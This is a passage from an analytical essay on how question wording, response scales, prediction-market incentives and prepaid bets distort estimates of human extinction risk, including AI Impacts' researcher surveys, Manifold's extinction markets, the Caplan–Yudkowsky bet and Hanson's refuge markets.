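Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich tested the effect of wording in 2003 by asking one question in two ways. They asked some participants for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than any other day of the next week, which suggests two possibilities, that it will be or that it won't. They asked others for the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which suggests seven possibilities, one for each day. The first group gave higher answers, closer to one half, while the second group's answers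 were closer to one seventh.

A simple way to write down this pull is

$$p=(1-\lambda)\,q+\frac{\lambda}{n},$$

where *q* is the probability the person would otherwise give, *n* is the number of options they have in mind, and *λ* is the weight they put on equal shares. For an event with a probability near one half, a weight of 10% hardly matters. But a person who would otherwise say 0.1% will say 5.1% when there are two options, and 1.5% when there are seven. A person who would otherwise say 1 in 15 million will say 5.0%, which happens to be the public's median. The weight of 10% is invented, so the match proves nothing, but it shows that a weak pull is enough to produce answers like the ones the institute received.

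Betting real money doesn't reliably remove the effect. In 2013, Ulrich Sonnemann, Colin Camerer and colleagues looked for it in four kinds of prediction market. They ran a short market in the laboratory and another over several weeks on basketball and World Cup football, and they examined existing markets on economic statistics and horse races. A range of outcomes generally cost more in total when it was split into several contracts than when it was sold as one. The researchers concede that any one of the four results could have a special explanation, but they know of none that explains them all. Traders could have profited by selling the overpriced contracts, but evidently too few did. The outcomes in these markets were much more likely than extinction, so it isn't known how large the effect would be at a price of one cent.

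### Naming the causes

People also judge an event more likely when a question lists the ways it could happen. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler called this *unpacking* in 1994. They asked Stanford students for the probability that a randomly chosen American death had a particular cause. The mean answer for "natural causes" was 58%. Students who judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately gave answers that added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the figure rose from 32% to 53% when the question listed accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes.

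Natural causes actually accounted for about 92% of deaths, so unpacking made the students' estimates more accurate in the first case and less accurate in the second. A list can remind people of dangers they had forgotten, but it can also lead them to assign too much probability to every item on it. Nobody can tell from the answers alone which has happened.

Adding up the probabilities given for separate causes can overstate the total risk. NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* reports 272 experts' forecasts of catastrophes with mass casualties or losses above $100 billion. The experts put the probability by 2030 at 21.5% for AI that acquires dangerous capabilities, 21% for cyberattacks and AI-enabled weapons, 18% for concentration of power, 16.6% for an AI arms race and 12.8% for false information. The five figures add up to 89.9%, but one catastrophe can count under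 several causes, so the probability of at least one catastrophe could be as low as 21.5%.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks, but each expert rated likelihood only for risks within their own expertise. This makes sense for getting informed answers, but it means that different people supplied the five probabilities and nobody had to reconcile them. When all the experts picked their top three concerns from the full list, weapons and cyberattacks was the most common choice at 26.8%, and only 21.6% picked dangerous capabilities, the category with the highest probability.

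Unpacking doesn't always inflate a total. The tournament's superforecasters gave probabilities for separate causes of extinction that added up to less than half of their probability for extinction from any cause. Practised forecasters may check their answers against each other, which Tversky and Koehler's students had no reason to do. They may also leave a large allowance for unlisted causes.

### Three wordings for AI researchers

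The best evidence on wording among specialists comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. It has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues four times since 2016. Each respondent gets one of three versions of its extinction question at random, so the groups should differ only by chance and by wording. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the general version asks for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The second version asks how likely that outcome is to result from humans being unable to control advanced AI. The third adds "within the next 100 years" to the general version.

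The 2023 results in the table are from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The newer round dates from December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish it until September 2026. Its figures appear in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report from Portfolio.

| Survey and wording | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, general | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
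| 2023, inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| 2023, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| 2024, general | part of 1,489 | 10% | 18.3% |
| 2024, all three together | 1,489 | at least 10% | 18.2% |

In 2023 the control wording produced the highest numbers, although the general wording should produce a probability at least as high. Every future in which uncontrolled AI destroys humanity is also one in which AI advances do so, and the general wording covers deliberate misuse as well. Given how widely the answers to the general question varied, chance alone would produce a gap of 3.2 points between groups of this size less than 1% of the time. The natural explanation is a mild form of unpacking, in which the words "inability to control" describe a scenario that respondents to the general question have to imagine for themselves.

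Adding the 100-year limit left the median unchanged and lowered the mean by 1.8 points, a drop small enough to be due to chance. This could mean that respondents expect nearly all of the danger within a century, or that they paid little attention to the deadline.

The answers to these three wordings differ very little compared with the 750,000-fold drop in the public survey. But all three are open questions answered in percentages, so we can't tell from them how the same researchers would have answered in odds.

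A fourth question asks respondents to divide 100% among five outcomes of advanced AI, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In 2023, 38% of respondents gave at least 10% to the worst outcome, compared with between 41.2% and 51.4% on the three extinction wordings. The share was lower even though "extremely bad" covers more than extinction and permanent disempowerment, and the question assumes that very advanced AI will exist. Partition dependence predicts lower answers here, because an equal split gives each of five options 20%, compared with 50% for each of two. However, the questions differ in too many other ways for this to be a proper test.

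A small shift in answers could have raised the general question's median from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. People like round numbers, so many answers are exactly 5% or 10%, and the median jumps from 5% to 10% when more than half of respondents answer 10% or higher. In 2024, 51% did so across the three wordings combined. The general question's mean, which doesn't jump in this way, rose by only 2.1 percentage points.

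Readers also need to know whether a figure is a mean or a median. IFLScience reported the 5% medians of 2023 as the "mean prediction", although the means were about three times higher. Confusing the two changed the headline risk more than any of AI Impacts' wording changes did.

Wording has a much larger effect on the survey's other forecasts. In the 2024 round, researchers expected a 50% chance by 2042 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than humans, but a 50% chance only by 2098 that every occupation could be automated. The dates should be close together, since an occupation is made up of tasks. Portfolio reports that the reason for the 56-year gap is unclear even to the survey's organisers. The answer format also affects these forecasts. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), some respondents give a probability for each of several fixed years,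 while others name the year for each of several fixed probabilities. The first group's answers tend to imply later dates.

### Does 5% mean 5%?

Grace responds to the worry that researchers write 5% when they mean something minuscule. She argues that a person who believes 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, not 5%. She also points out that many respondents gave 10% or 50%, and that it would be strange if they too meant tiny probabilities. To her knowledge, only the institute's public survey has shown the enormous drop, and nobody has established that its lower answers are more reliable.

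The first reply addresses rounding but doesn't rule out that the scale itself influences the answers. The public's median was also 5%, and the same sample then gave 1 in 15 million in another format, so a median of 5% clearly can depend on the format. AI researchers handle probabilities far more often than the average graduate does, which makes such a large drop unlikely among them, but none of the AI Impacts surveys has tested this.

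Her best evidence is that researchers who had thought a lot about the social effects of very advanced AI gave answers similar to or somewhat higher than those of the others. If people wrote 5% merely because they hadn't considered how rare an event can be, we would expect further thought to lower their answers. The comparison is imperfect because people who already find the danger plausible have more reason to think about it.

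In 2023, respondents who had given the subject little or very little thought had the same median as everyone else, 5%. Grace cites this to show that worried researchers haven't skewed the result by taking part more often, and it is good evidence for that. But it also casts some doubt on whether 5% is a considered judgement.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that a question framed around extinction inherently promotes the idea of an existential threat. The survey has some protection against this, because the invitation doesn't mention risk and half the respondents answered questions about everyday harms such as misinformation before extinction came up even as an example. The objection is stronger against the phrase "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Grace concedes that nobody knows how much of the stated probability is for literal extinction,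 and some respondents' written comments suggest the share is low. A headline about a 5% or 10% chance of extinction therefore overstates what respondents said.

The question also doesn't specify what people should assume about government action. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, quotes quartiles of 1%, 10% and 25% from the December 2024 survey and concludes that the field can't agree on anything. One of his readers observes that some of the optimists are surely counting on a ban or strict regulation. Two researchers who agree about how dangerous the technology is could therefore give 1% and 25% because they expect different policies. A politician who took the 1% as a reason not to regulate would then be rejecting the regulation that the researcher had assumed.

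In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models the question in its general wording. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the 1,321 researchers. Kauk suspects that the models largely repeat what people have published, including the survey results themselves. The models mentioned surveys, experts or the like in 18% of their explanations.

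The models' task differed slightly from the researchers'. Kauk copied the question word for word, but the same message also listed four possible causes of the disaster with vivid examples, including bioterrorism and AIs that seek power. The models processed this list before answering, but Kauk used only one prompt, so the list's effect is unknown. Testing a prompt without the list, or one that asks for odds, would take an afternoon, so language models offer a quick way to look for wording effects before testing them on people.

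### A slider that stops at 1%

In November 2020, readers of the forum LessWrong could answer a set of polls on AI by clicking on a bar inside a post. The polls used Elicit, then a forecasting tool, with a slider from 1% to 99%. One poll was about whether artificial general intelligence would cause an existential catastrophe if everyone working on AI alignment continued their work. Another was about the same outcome if the alignment community stopped its work.

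The lowest answer this slider allows is 1%, so someone who believes the risk is 0.1% has to give an answer ten times too high. Someone who believes it is one in a billion gives the same answer as someone who really believes 1%. If most readers had believed 0.1%, the median would have been 1%, and nobody could have told from the answers that the slider's minimum was the cause. The minimum also hides changes. A reader who thinks the risk is 0.1% with the alignment community and 0.5% without it believes the community removes four fifths of the risk, but the slider records 1% both times, as if the community made no difference.

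Most commenters had no trouble with the floor because their answers were so high. One gave 53% with the alignment community's work and 93% without it, and the highest answer to the first poll at one point was 85%. But the floor prevented confident optimists from entering their actual probabilities, which biases any average upwards.

The 1% floor caused more obvious confusion in a later set of polls on the forum, which included a question about how far extra money would reduce the risk of extinction from AI. One reader thought the money would make matters worse and found no way to say so. The polls' creator, who had been unable to set a range other than 1 to 99, suggested reading 1% as "1% or less (including negative)". An answer of 1% could then mean a small benefit, no benefit, or harm.

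Wording also caused problems in the 2020 polls. Three questions referred to a doubling of "world GDP growth", although the writers meant a doubling of the world economy. Read literally, a rise in annual growth from 0.5% to 1% would count. The writers added corrected versions after a reader noticed the error. Another reader had assumed that "catastrophic" meant hundreds of thousands of deaths. When he learned that a near-fatal accident in a hospital would count, he decided that one of his answers had been far too high. Users could also see who had predicted what, and at least one consciously tried not to follow the others.

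Four of the polls allowed a useful check. Write *A* for an existential catastrophe from AI and *B* for the economy doubling over four years before it ever doubles in one. Anyone who answers for *A*, for *B*, and for *A* with and without *B* must satisfy

$$P(A)=P(A\mid B)P(B)+P(A\mid \text{not } B)P(\text{not } B).$$

One user's intuitive estimate of the last conditional probability was 41%, but his other three answers implied 47.6%, and he decided to enter the calculated number. A second user objected that the last answer was no more likely to be wrong than the others, and that he should adjust all four until they were consistent and still felt right. This is good advice whenever one person answers every question in a linked set.

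### Which remedies have been tested

The 1999 experiments found that a printed scale reduces fifty-fifty answers. Instructions might also help. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, tells respondents that 50% means an event is as likely to occur as not. The survey didn't compare people who saw this explanation with people who didn't, so we don't know whether it changes their answers.

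Adding verbal labels to a probability scale helps little with questions about extinction. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes a vertical scale marked with both numbers and phrases, developed through four studies to let specialists give many conditional probabilities quickly. It was meant for judgements such as how deeply a tumour has grown. The lowest label above "impossible" is "improbable", at 15%, so every published estimate of extinction from a skilled forecasting group would fall in the unlabelled space between the two.

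Logarithmic scales suit very small probabilities much better, because they give the step from 0.01% to 0.1% as much room as the step from 1% to 10%. In 2000, Steven Woloshin, Lisa Schwartz and colleagues tested an ordinary scale from 0% to 100% with a magnifying glass drawn over the bottom end, which spread out the values below 1% logarithmically. People used it to give reasonably consistent answers about health risks. Health researchers can compare such answers with real death rates, but there are no comparable rates for human extinction, so a finer scale may only record guesses in more detail.

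The public survey showed that odds and examples together can change answers enormously, but not that they improve them, so the evidence for using odds is weaker than the size of the effect suggests. Changing the format also doesn't always matter much. *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014) reviews weather experiments in which it made relatively little difference whether people saw a forecast as a frequency or as a probability. However, those people were reading forecasts of familiar events, which is much easier than producing a number for an event that has never happened.

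Comparison with known risks has the same problem, since the only large test combined it with odds. Forecasters have suggested gentler versions. A survey could ask first for the order of magnitude, say between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then for a number. It could also show people what their answers imply. Someone who gives 1% for extinction from any disease and 0.8% for extinction from a natural pandemic would see that they attribute 80% of the risk to natural pandemics, and could revise either number. AI's share stayed steady in the public survey, which suggests that people may be better at such comparisons than at absolute levels, although two pairs of medians are weak evidence.

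A proper trial of these remedies would test several question formats on randomly chosen groups. It would ask about rare events whose frequencies researchers know but respondents don't, to see which format brings people's estimates closest to the true frequencies. The trial could also ask about extinction, but researchers would have to judge the formats by the answers about events with known frequencies.

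Even a good format has a default answer, the midpoint of its scale. On a logarithmic slider from 1 in 100 million to certainty, that midpoint is 1 in 10,000. If a respondent has no idea and clicks the middle, the slider records 0.01%, where an ordinary scale from 0% to 100% would record 50%.

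## Manifold's extinction markets and the payout no winner can collect

Traders on a prediction market respond to a price, so they don't have to invent a probability or place it on a scale. On most subjects, this gives a market an advantage over a survey. But anyone who correctly bets Yes on human extinction will be dead when the payment is due.

### Mana and the extinction questions

Anyone can write a yes/no question on Manifold and open a market on it. According to Manifold's FAQ, new users receive 500 units of a play currency called mana, which they can spend on shares but can't convert to cash. For a while the site also had sweepcash, a second currency that winners could redeem for dollars. In March 2025, Manifold told its investors that it had shut down sweepcash and returned to play money.

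Manifold's *Will humanity go extinct before 2030* resolves NO if at least one human is alive on 1 January 2030. Its creator took the definition of a human from Metaculus and noticed that, under this definition, YES holders could collect only if everyone had uploaded their minds to computers. The question would then resolve YES, and the uploads could claim their winnings if Manifold still existed. Someone who buys YES for the payout is therefore betting on universal uploading before 2030.

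Other questions name AI as the cause. In June 2026, Dillard's *Manifold Creator* page showed a price of 14% for AI wiping out humanity before 2100, with 814 traders. *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, probably written in early 2025, gives prices for several deadlines. For 2030, a question by Martin Randall stood at 5%, and one by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who considers extinction highly likely, stood at 13%. The prices for 2060, 2080, 2100 and 2150 were all 12% or 13%.

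Prices in these markets are sometimes inconsistent. At one point, extinction from any cause before 2030 had a lower price than extinction caused by AI before 2030, although the first includes the second. The creator of the any-cause question blamed the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a detailed story more likely than a general one. He added that the incentives of a market "turn into a negative" on existential risk. On another subject, traders could buy YES on the lower-priced question and NO on the higher-priced one until the prices were consistent. On extinction, YES shares would be a waste of money, so traders might buy NO and bring the higher price down, but they wouldn't buy YES to bring the lower price up.

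### What a share is worth to someone who keeps it

Suppose each winning share pays $1 and a trader keeps hers until the question resolves. A YES share pays only when she is dead, so she shouldn't pay anything for it, even if she is certain that extinction is coming.

A NO share pays $1 at the deadline if people are still alive, so its value to a trader depends on what else she could do with the money. Suppose the question closes in four years and she can earn 4% a year elsewhere. If YES costs 10 cents, NO costs 90 cents, which would grow to $1.05 elsewhere, so she doesn't buy NO. If YES costs 20 cents, NO costs 80 cents, which would grow to only 94 cents. She then buys NO, which lowers the YES price. She breaks even when NO costs 85.5 cents and YES costs 14.5 cents, so buy-and-hold traders have no reason to correct a YES price between 0 and 14.5 cents.

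Her opinion about extinction makes no difference to this. Write *q* for the probability she gives it, *p* for the YES price, *r* for the annual return elsewhere and *n* for the number of years. On average a NO share brings her (1 − *q*) × 1. The same money invested elsewhere brings her (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)(1 + *r*)ⁿ, because savings are as useless after extinction as shares are. The factor (1 − *q*) cancels, and she buys NO only if

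$$p>1-\frac{1}{(1+r)^n}.$$

Someone who thinks extinction is impossible and someone who thinks it is 90% likely therefore stop buying NO at the same price. The table shows the highest YES price at which neither has a reason to buy NO.

| Annual return elsewhere | 4 years to run | 34 years | 74 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.9% | 28.7% | 52.1% |
| 4% | 14.5% | 73.6% | 94.5% |
| 10% | 31.7% | 96.1% | 99.9% |

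For a deadline of 2100, the right-hand column applies, and at a 4% return almost any price could persist.

The cancellation assumes that she would otherwise have kept the money invested until the deadline. If she would rather spend it while she can, a NO share is worth only (1 − *q*)/(1 + *r*)ⁿ to her. At a 20% risk of extinction within four years, that is 68 cents, so she wouldn't buy NO when the YES price is below about 32%. Beliefs about extinction can therefore affect how far traders push the YES price down, but they still give nobody a reason to push it up.

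The top of the range also falls as the deadline approaches. At a 4% return, it is 14.5% with four years left, 11.1% with three, 7.5% with two and 3.8% with one. If NO buyers are holding the price at that limit, the price will fall every year even without news about the risk, and a reader could easily mistake the decline for evidence that the risk has fallen.

The prices for 2060 to 2150 were far below this limit, which at a 4% return rises from about 75% for 2060 to 99% for 2150. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* takes the nearly identical prices as a sign that traders expect little danger after 2060. Traders may well believe that, but anyone who disagreed couldn't have profited by raising the later prices. So the prices may also be similar because people entered much the same number without considering the deadline.

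### Interest, loans and resale

Mana doesn't earn a bank's 4%, and a trader's main alternative is to bet it on another question. If she is skilled enough to increase her mana by half every year, the four-year range extends to 80%. Even at a 4% return, a 5% chance each year that Manifold closes would raise the top of the four-year range from 14.5% to about 30%.

Interest on shares would compensate her for waiting. *Problems with Manifold's Loan System* argues that interest can keep a fair bet fair even for someone who discounts future profits. If positions earned 2% while the alternative earned 4%, the top of the four-year range would fall from 14.5% to about 8%. If positions also earned 4%, the top would fall to zero for any deadline. By January 2026 the site was paying 5% a year, according to Manifold's *New financial system*.

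On an ordinary long-term question, this should bring the price closer to what traders believe, because it makes both YES and NO more attractive to hold. On an extinction question, the range narrows towards zero. NO becomes worth buying at any YES price above zero, while still no one can collect the YES payout. A trader can collect interest on a YES share, but she could earn the same interest on a question where she could also collect her winnings.

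In a January 2026 discussion on Manifold, opponents of universal interest replied that it doesn't remove a good bettor's opportunity cost. One argued that people avoid long-term questions mainly because they get no feedback or reward, and wondered whether Manifold would still exist in 2029. If that explanation is right, interest would attract few traders to a question about 2100.

Loans help less than interest does. They return some of the mana that a bet ties up, but *Problems with Manifold's Loan System* points out that a bet always costs more than the loan returns, and that the trader must pay for the bet first. Under the January 2026 terms, a loan costs 0.03% a day, or about 11% a year, which falls to 6% after subtracting the interest the position earns. A trader who buys NO entirely with borrowed mana would therefore need YES to be priced at about 21% to break even on a four-year question.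 Manifold also limits borrowing on any one market to 5% of a user's net worth.

Someone who expects the world to end has a reason to borrow for things she can enjoy beforehand, since she doesn't expect to have to repay the loan. That reason doesn't apply to borrowing mana for YES shares, which she can't enjoy beforehand. If humanity survives, she owes the mana and her shares are worthless.

Resale does give a YES share some value. An early guide on Manifold advises users to buy low and sell once others have raised the price. Someone who buys YES at 5% and sells at 10% after alarming news doubles the mana she put in, and she collects it before any extinction. She is betting on what other traders will pay, so she doesn't need to think extinction is likely. But nobody should want to buy YES on the last day, so nobody should expect to resell it the day before, and the same reasoning extends back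 to the opening of the market. Traders who followed this reasoning all the way back would never buy YES, so resale works only while they expect others not to follow it.

### Why people trade anyway

Hundreds of people have traded on these questions, though their trades often make little sense as investments. Manifold explained in a 2023 article that all its markets opened at 50%. If the 2100 question did too, the traders who pushed it down to 14% paid at least half a mana for each share that will return one mana in the distant future. Unless they planned to resell, they probably thought 50% was far too high and wanted to say so.

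Traders also bet for reputation. The FAQ describes play-money traders as competing for "social prestige and sense of progression", and a purchase shows other users what the buyer thinks. Small bets can also move a price. The 2023 article describes how bets of about 300 mana, then worth around $3, caused visible spikes in a new market on whether a public statement about AI risk would soon appear.

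A commenter on Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets*, a list of such questions, calls many of them "mana-weighted polls" because their traders can't benefit from YES. People with more mana can move the price further, and many of them earned it by forecasting well, which is usually a good reason to give them more influence. But they earned it on questions that resolved, and they also give up the most by leaving mana in a question about 2100. Later traders can also reverse earlier trades, so the price may reflect the opinion of whoever traded last more than the average opinion.

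Many people seem to have little reason to distort their answers in these markets, because no real money is involved. But sincere answers don't make the price more informative than a survey, which at least records who answered. The 14% for 2100 is close to the mean answers of AI researchers in 2023 and far above the 1% on Metaculus, where unpaid scores have a similar fault. Published estimates vary so much that almost any price between 1% and 20% would agree with one of them.

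Manifold's general accuracy doesn't show that its extinction forecasts are accurate either. In March 2025, Manifold said its forecasts were within 4 percentage points of the true probability on average. That is useful for an election, but 4 points is the difference between a 1% and a 5% chance of extinction. The figure also has to come from questions with known outcomes. The 2023 article praises markets for giving a "realistic outside view" but concedes that this may be less true of AI extinction.

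Yudkowsky's question closes before its deadline and returns everyone's stake, one of several designs meant to pay traders while they are alive. It stood at 13% when Randall's stood at 5%. The missing payout may have lowered Randall's price, but *Probability of AI-caused disaster* suggests that people who share Yudkowsky's views may also be more likely to find his question.

Thin trading produces odd prices even when winners can collect. In another set of Manifold questions, an AI disaster that kills at least 10,000 people before 2029 stood at 56%, higher than the 55% for one that kills at least 1,000. Each question had fewer than 15 traders. In March 2025, a question with seven traders on whether AI would kill more than 5% of humanity before 2030 stood at 5%. That equals Randall's price for AI killing everyone, and together the two prices would imply that an AI disaster of that size never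 leaves survivors.

### How extinction risk affects other prices

Extinction would cancel every other bet too, so it can distort the price of any question whose answer is related to survival. A toy model posted on LessWrong uses a die. A share pays $1 if the die shows 4, 5 or 6, so the true probability is 50%. But if it shows 1, which stands for extinction, everyone gets their stake back. For someone who pays *p*, the expected profit is

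$$0.5\times 1+\tfrac{1}{6}\,p-p=0.5-\tfrac{5}{6}\,p,$$

which is zero at *p* = 0.60. Five rolls settle the bet and three of them win, so the share trades at 60 cents.

In general, if *E* is the event and *X* is extinction before the market pays, the break-even price is the probability of *E* given survival:

$$P(E\mid \text{not }X)=P(E)\,\frac{1-P(X\mid E)}{1-P(X)}.$$

If *E* is extinction itself, the numerator is zero, so the price is zero. If extinction is equally likely with or without *E*, the fraction is one and the price is undistorted. In the die model, for example, the price stays at 60 cents if we add a 10% chance of cancellation that doesn't depend on the roll.

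The refund is the least realistic assumption, because nobody gets a stake back after extinction. The model still works for traders who would have left the money unspent until the market paid, or who borrowed it and would have to repay only if they survived. A trader who would otherwise have spent the money gives up that spending in every future. She values YES at 50 cents, its chance of paying, and NO at 33 cents, because NO pays only on a 2 or a 3. She therefore buys YES below 50 cents, buys NO when YES is above 67 cents, and does nothing in between. If all traders were like her, nobody would have reason to correct any price in that range, including 60 cents.

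Timing also matters, because extinction cancels a bet only if it happens before the payout. Suppose traders bet on whether a president will press a button that launches nuclear weapons three weeks later. The market pays out before the launch, so the risk of dying in the war shouldn't change the price. Similarly, if a law would make AI safer in 2030, that gives traders no reason to pay more for a bet settling in 2027 that it will pass. They would pay more only if its passage suggested that the world was already safer before the payout.

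A disaster that kills only some people can also have this effect. Suppose a plague that would kill half of humanity has a 10% chance of happening, and traders are as likely to die as anyone else. Traders who care only about money they can spend themselves would pay about 5 cents for a YES share. Many people also care about what they leave to their families, and they would pay closer to 10 cents. Extinction leaves no heirs, so concern for family wouldn't raise the price in an extinction market.

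Traders would also have to agree about the risk of cancellation. In the die model, someone who ignores it values the share at 50 cents and bets against anyone paying 60, so the price could settle in between. The model shows what a consistent trader would do, but it is not evidence that real traders behave this way.

For now the effect is probably too small to notice. Suppose there is a 3% chance of extinction within a year, mostly from AI, but only a 0.2% chance if China invades Taiwan and halts the production of advanced chips. A share that pays out if China invades, and would otherwise cost 9 cents, would then be worth about 9.3 cents. If the two risks were 30% and 2%, it would be worth 12.6 cents. But the invasion could also start a nuclear war, and if that added more risk than the delay to AI removed, the share would be worth less than 9 cents.

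## Bets and markets designed to pay while people are alive

Nobody can collect on an ordinary bet that humanity will go extinct, so economists and forecasters have designed bets and markets that pay out earlier or pay only on what survivors can observe. Most of these designs change what the bet is about, so the number they produce often isn't a probability of extinction.

### Paying the pessimist in advance

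In January 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan sent Eliezer Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030. Because Caplan paid first, Yudkowsky can spend the $100 even if he is right and the world ends.

Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* reproduces the full terms, which Yudkowsky wrote. They don't exactly match human extinction. Caplan wins if any biological humans still live on the Earth's surface, even if an AI has killed nearly everyone. Under the terms as written, he also wins if everyone is dead because somebody deliberately used an AI to end the world. The claim and the debt can both pass to heirs, so neither man's death cancels the bet.

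Suppose a pessimist gives the end of the world a probability of *q* and discounts future money at a rate of *r* a year after inflation. Over *n* years, the bet is worth taking if $100 now is worth more than the expected repayment:

$$100>\frac{(1-q)\times 200}{(1+r)^n},\qquad\text{or}\qquad q>1-\frac{(1+r)^n}{2}.$$

With 13 years to run and a 2% rate, (1 + *r*)ⁿ is 1.29, so the break-even probability is about 35%. At 4% it is about 17%, and at 5.5% it is zero. Someone who accepts these terms may therefore believe the end is more likely than not, or may just be impatient.

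The pessimist may also expect not to repay. One commenter on Caplan's original announcement (2017) thought the main uncertainty was whether both men would remember the bet and bother to settle it. If *d* is the chance that the pessimist doesn't repay, given that the world survives, the 2 in the formula becomes 2(1 − *d*). The table shows the effect of a 20% chance.

| Years to run | Discount rate | Break-even if repayment is certain | Break-even with a 20% chance of default |
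|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 2% | 35% | 19% |
| 13 | 4% | 17% | below zero |
| 4 | 2% | 46% | 32% |
| 4 | 4% | 42% | 27% |

Another reader, the economist Scott Sumner, asked how the bet differs from any other loan, since mortgages wouldn't be repaid after the end of the world either. A pessimist who borrows $100 from a bank at 4% above inflation will owe about $167 in 2030 if the world survives. That is cheaper than Caplan's $200, whatever the pessimist believes about AI. The break-even figures therefore apply only to people who can't or wouldn't borrow more cheaply elsewhere.

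We can infer even less about Caplan's probability from his side of the bet. If he would otherwise have saved the $100 until 2030, his probability cancels out, as it does for buyers of NO shares on Manifold. He describes the deal as mainly a bet that real interest rates will stay below 5.5%, and says he would have given the same odds on the world ending from any cause.

Yudkowsky doesn't offer the bet as an estimate either. In a comment, he explains that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, while Caplan kept winning his. He asked Caplan to bet on the world's survival to "exploit" this pattern, and stresses that this motive doesn't necessarily reflect a strong view about the risk.

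Greg Colbourn, a supporter of the campaign group PauseAI, has since taken the pessimist's side of two shorter bets. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, the optimist in one of them reports paying €10,000 to PauseAI. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they owe €20,000, adjusted for inflation since April 2024. In the other bet, described in Caplan's *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026), Colbourn received $250 and owes $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives until 2030.

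This bet runs for less than four years, so interest matters much less, and Colbourn's break-even probability is above 40% at either interest rate in the table if he is sure to repay. But he may also value money for PauseAI now more than later, since he presumably hopes the campaign will reduce the risk. A bet also shows only whether each person's probability is above or below the break-even. The optimist in the €10,000 bet puts the risk of extinction at about 1 in 10 million a year, so the two could have agreed on almost any odds.

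A market could get a more precise number by letting pessimists compete to offer the largest repayment. For small probabilities, though, interest would affect the repayment much more than the risk of extinction would. Over four years at 4%, someone who thinks extinction is impossible would promise up to $117 for $100 now, and someone who gives it a 1% chance would promise about $118. The difference equals about a quarter of a percentage point of interest a year, which could just as easily reflect a slightly worse credit rating. Prepaid bets can identify people who expect extinction soon, but they can't distinguish the Metaculus median of 1% from zero.

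One reader of the 2017 announcement says he made a bet with Yudkowsky on a different event. He paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 and, by his account, will get $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates unaligned superintelligent AI and the world survives. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky profits on average if the chance of both happening is below 1%. The chance could be that low because such an AI would kill everyone or because nobody will build one, so the bet doesn't show how likely Yudkowsky thought extinction was.

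### Tickets to a refuge

The economist Robin Hanson looked for something people could buy now that would stay valuable until very close to the end. In *Refuge Markets*, he proposes tickets for places in a shelter, perhaps in a mine, with years of food and a permanent crew of experts. Each ticket lets its holder stay there for a set period. If disaster strikes during the stay, the experts seal the doors with the holder inside.

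Ticket prices would also depend on interest rates, general wealth and how pleasant a week underground is. In *Compare Refuge, Resort*, Hanson therefore pairs each refuge with a nearby resort that offers an equally spartan life but little protection. His disaster indicator is the price of a refuge ticket divided by the price of a resort ticket. He estimates that a refuge for 36 people would cost $2 million for four years, or just under $14,000 per person per year.

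A simple model shows what the indicator measures. Let *H* be the price of a resort ticket, *s* the chance of a disaster that seals the refuge during the stay, and *V* what it is worth to the holder to be inside when that happens. Then

$$\frac{\text{refuge price}}{\text{resort price}}=1+\frac{sV}{H}.$$

If a week at the resort costs $500, a place in a sealed refuge is worth $5 million, and the chance of disaster is 1 in 100,000, the ratio is 1.10. The ratio is the same if the chance is 1 in 20,000 and the place is worth $1 million. The price reflects the probability multiplied by the value of surviving, and people may differ greatly in how much they would pay to outlive civilisation.

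Comparisons between policies avoid much of this problem. Hanson suggests selling some tickets that are valid only if a government starts a geoengineering programme and others that are valid only if it doesn't. Suppose the ratio is 1.10 with the programme and 1.05 without it. If *V* and *H* are the same in both cases, they cancel, and we can infer that traders expect the programme to double the risk.

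Ticket holders would have more time to reach a refuge in a slow pandemic than in a nuclear war, so a policy that made pandemics more likely and wars less likely could raise ticket prices without raising the total risk. Readers also doubted that anyone would honour the tickets in a real disaster, when people in power could seize them. Hanson replies that prices work as long as there is a substantial chance that the refuge will honour tickets, and that policy comparisons go wrong only if this chance depends on the policy. This is reasonable for comparisons, but any doubt about admission still lowers *V*, and so lowers the risk estimate from a single ratio.

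Refuge tickets would measure the risk of disasters that some people could survive with preparation, but not the risk of extinction itself. A ticket gives no protection in a disaster that also kills everyone in the refuges, so the risk of such a disaster adds nothing to the price. Ticket prices for several grades of refuge could show how severe a disaster traders expect, but only up to what the strongest refuge could withstand. Hanson accepts that someone would have to subsidise the scheme to get this information.

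Stuart Armstrong, who works on existential risk, raises a different objection in *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses*. He argues that traders who overestimate the risk gradually lose money, while those who underestimate it lose nothing until a disaster happens. If the true risk is 1% a year, there is an 82% chance of 20 years without a disaster. During those years, people who sell refuge tickets far too cheaply make steady profits, and as they grow richer they have more influence over the price.

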